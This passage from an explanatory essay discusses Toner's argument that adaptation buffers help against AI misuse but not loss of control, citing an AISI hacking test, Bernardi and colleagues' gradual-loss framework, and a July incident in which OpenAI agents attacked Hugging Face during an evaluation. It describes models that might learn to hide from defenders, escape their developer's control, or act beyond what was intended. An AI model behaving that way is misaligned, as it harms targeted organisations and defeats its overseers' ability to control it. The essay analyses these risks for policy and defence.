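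The company with the strongest model also has to stay ahead in the relevant ability. A lead in programming or mathematics doesn't help much against an engineered virus. Even a model that designs an excellent vaccine can't shorten every clinical trial or build a factory. Toner accepts that frontier models can defend against weaker ones to some extent and in some cases. She regards this as one use of the adaptation buffer, but not as a reason to think staying ahead is enough.

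AISI has not yet tested this directly for hacking. Its December network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders to respond to an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours. A good security team might catch it in that time, but the model might also learn to hide. A test with one model attacking and a stronger model defending would be more informative, especially if the defenders had to protect an ordinary organisation with old equipment and few staff.

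### Why the argument does not extend to loss of control

Toner applies the idea of adaptation buffers only to misuse. People have long adapted to criminals and hostile states using new tools, and she expects AI misuse to be a variation on that problem. She is much less confident that society could adapt to losing control of a machine smarter and more capable than people, because people have no experience with such machines.

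The timing also differs. A misuser usually has to wait for a dangerous capability to spread, and defenders can use that lag to prepare. If the most capable system in the world escapes its developer's control, the danger arrives at the frontier and L is zero, so defenders have only whatever warning came before. They also can't rely on a stronger safeguarded system to contain it, because none exists yet, and other systems built the same way might have the same fault.

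Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to loss of control, but the process they describe is gradual. In their example, companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people can no longer supervise the results. A government could limit automation in important jobs, require human approval and audits, and remove a system that makes harmful decisions. Those measures depend on people noticing the problem while they can still reverse it, which is plausible for a gradual loss of control but not for a sudden one.

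The break-in at Hugging Face in July falls between the two. OpenAI's agents attacked during an OpenAI evaluation, so Hugging Face had no time to prepare for them. It still defended itself with help from GLM-5.2, so ordinary defences can help against agents that act in ways their developer never intended, at least while those agents are no more capable than those of mid-2026.
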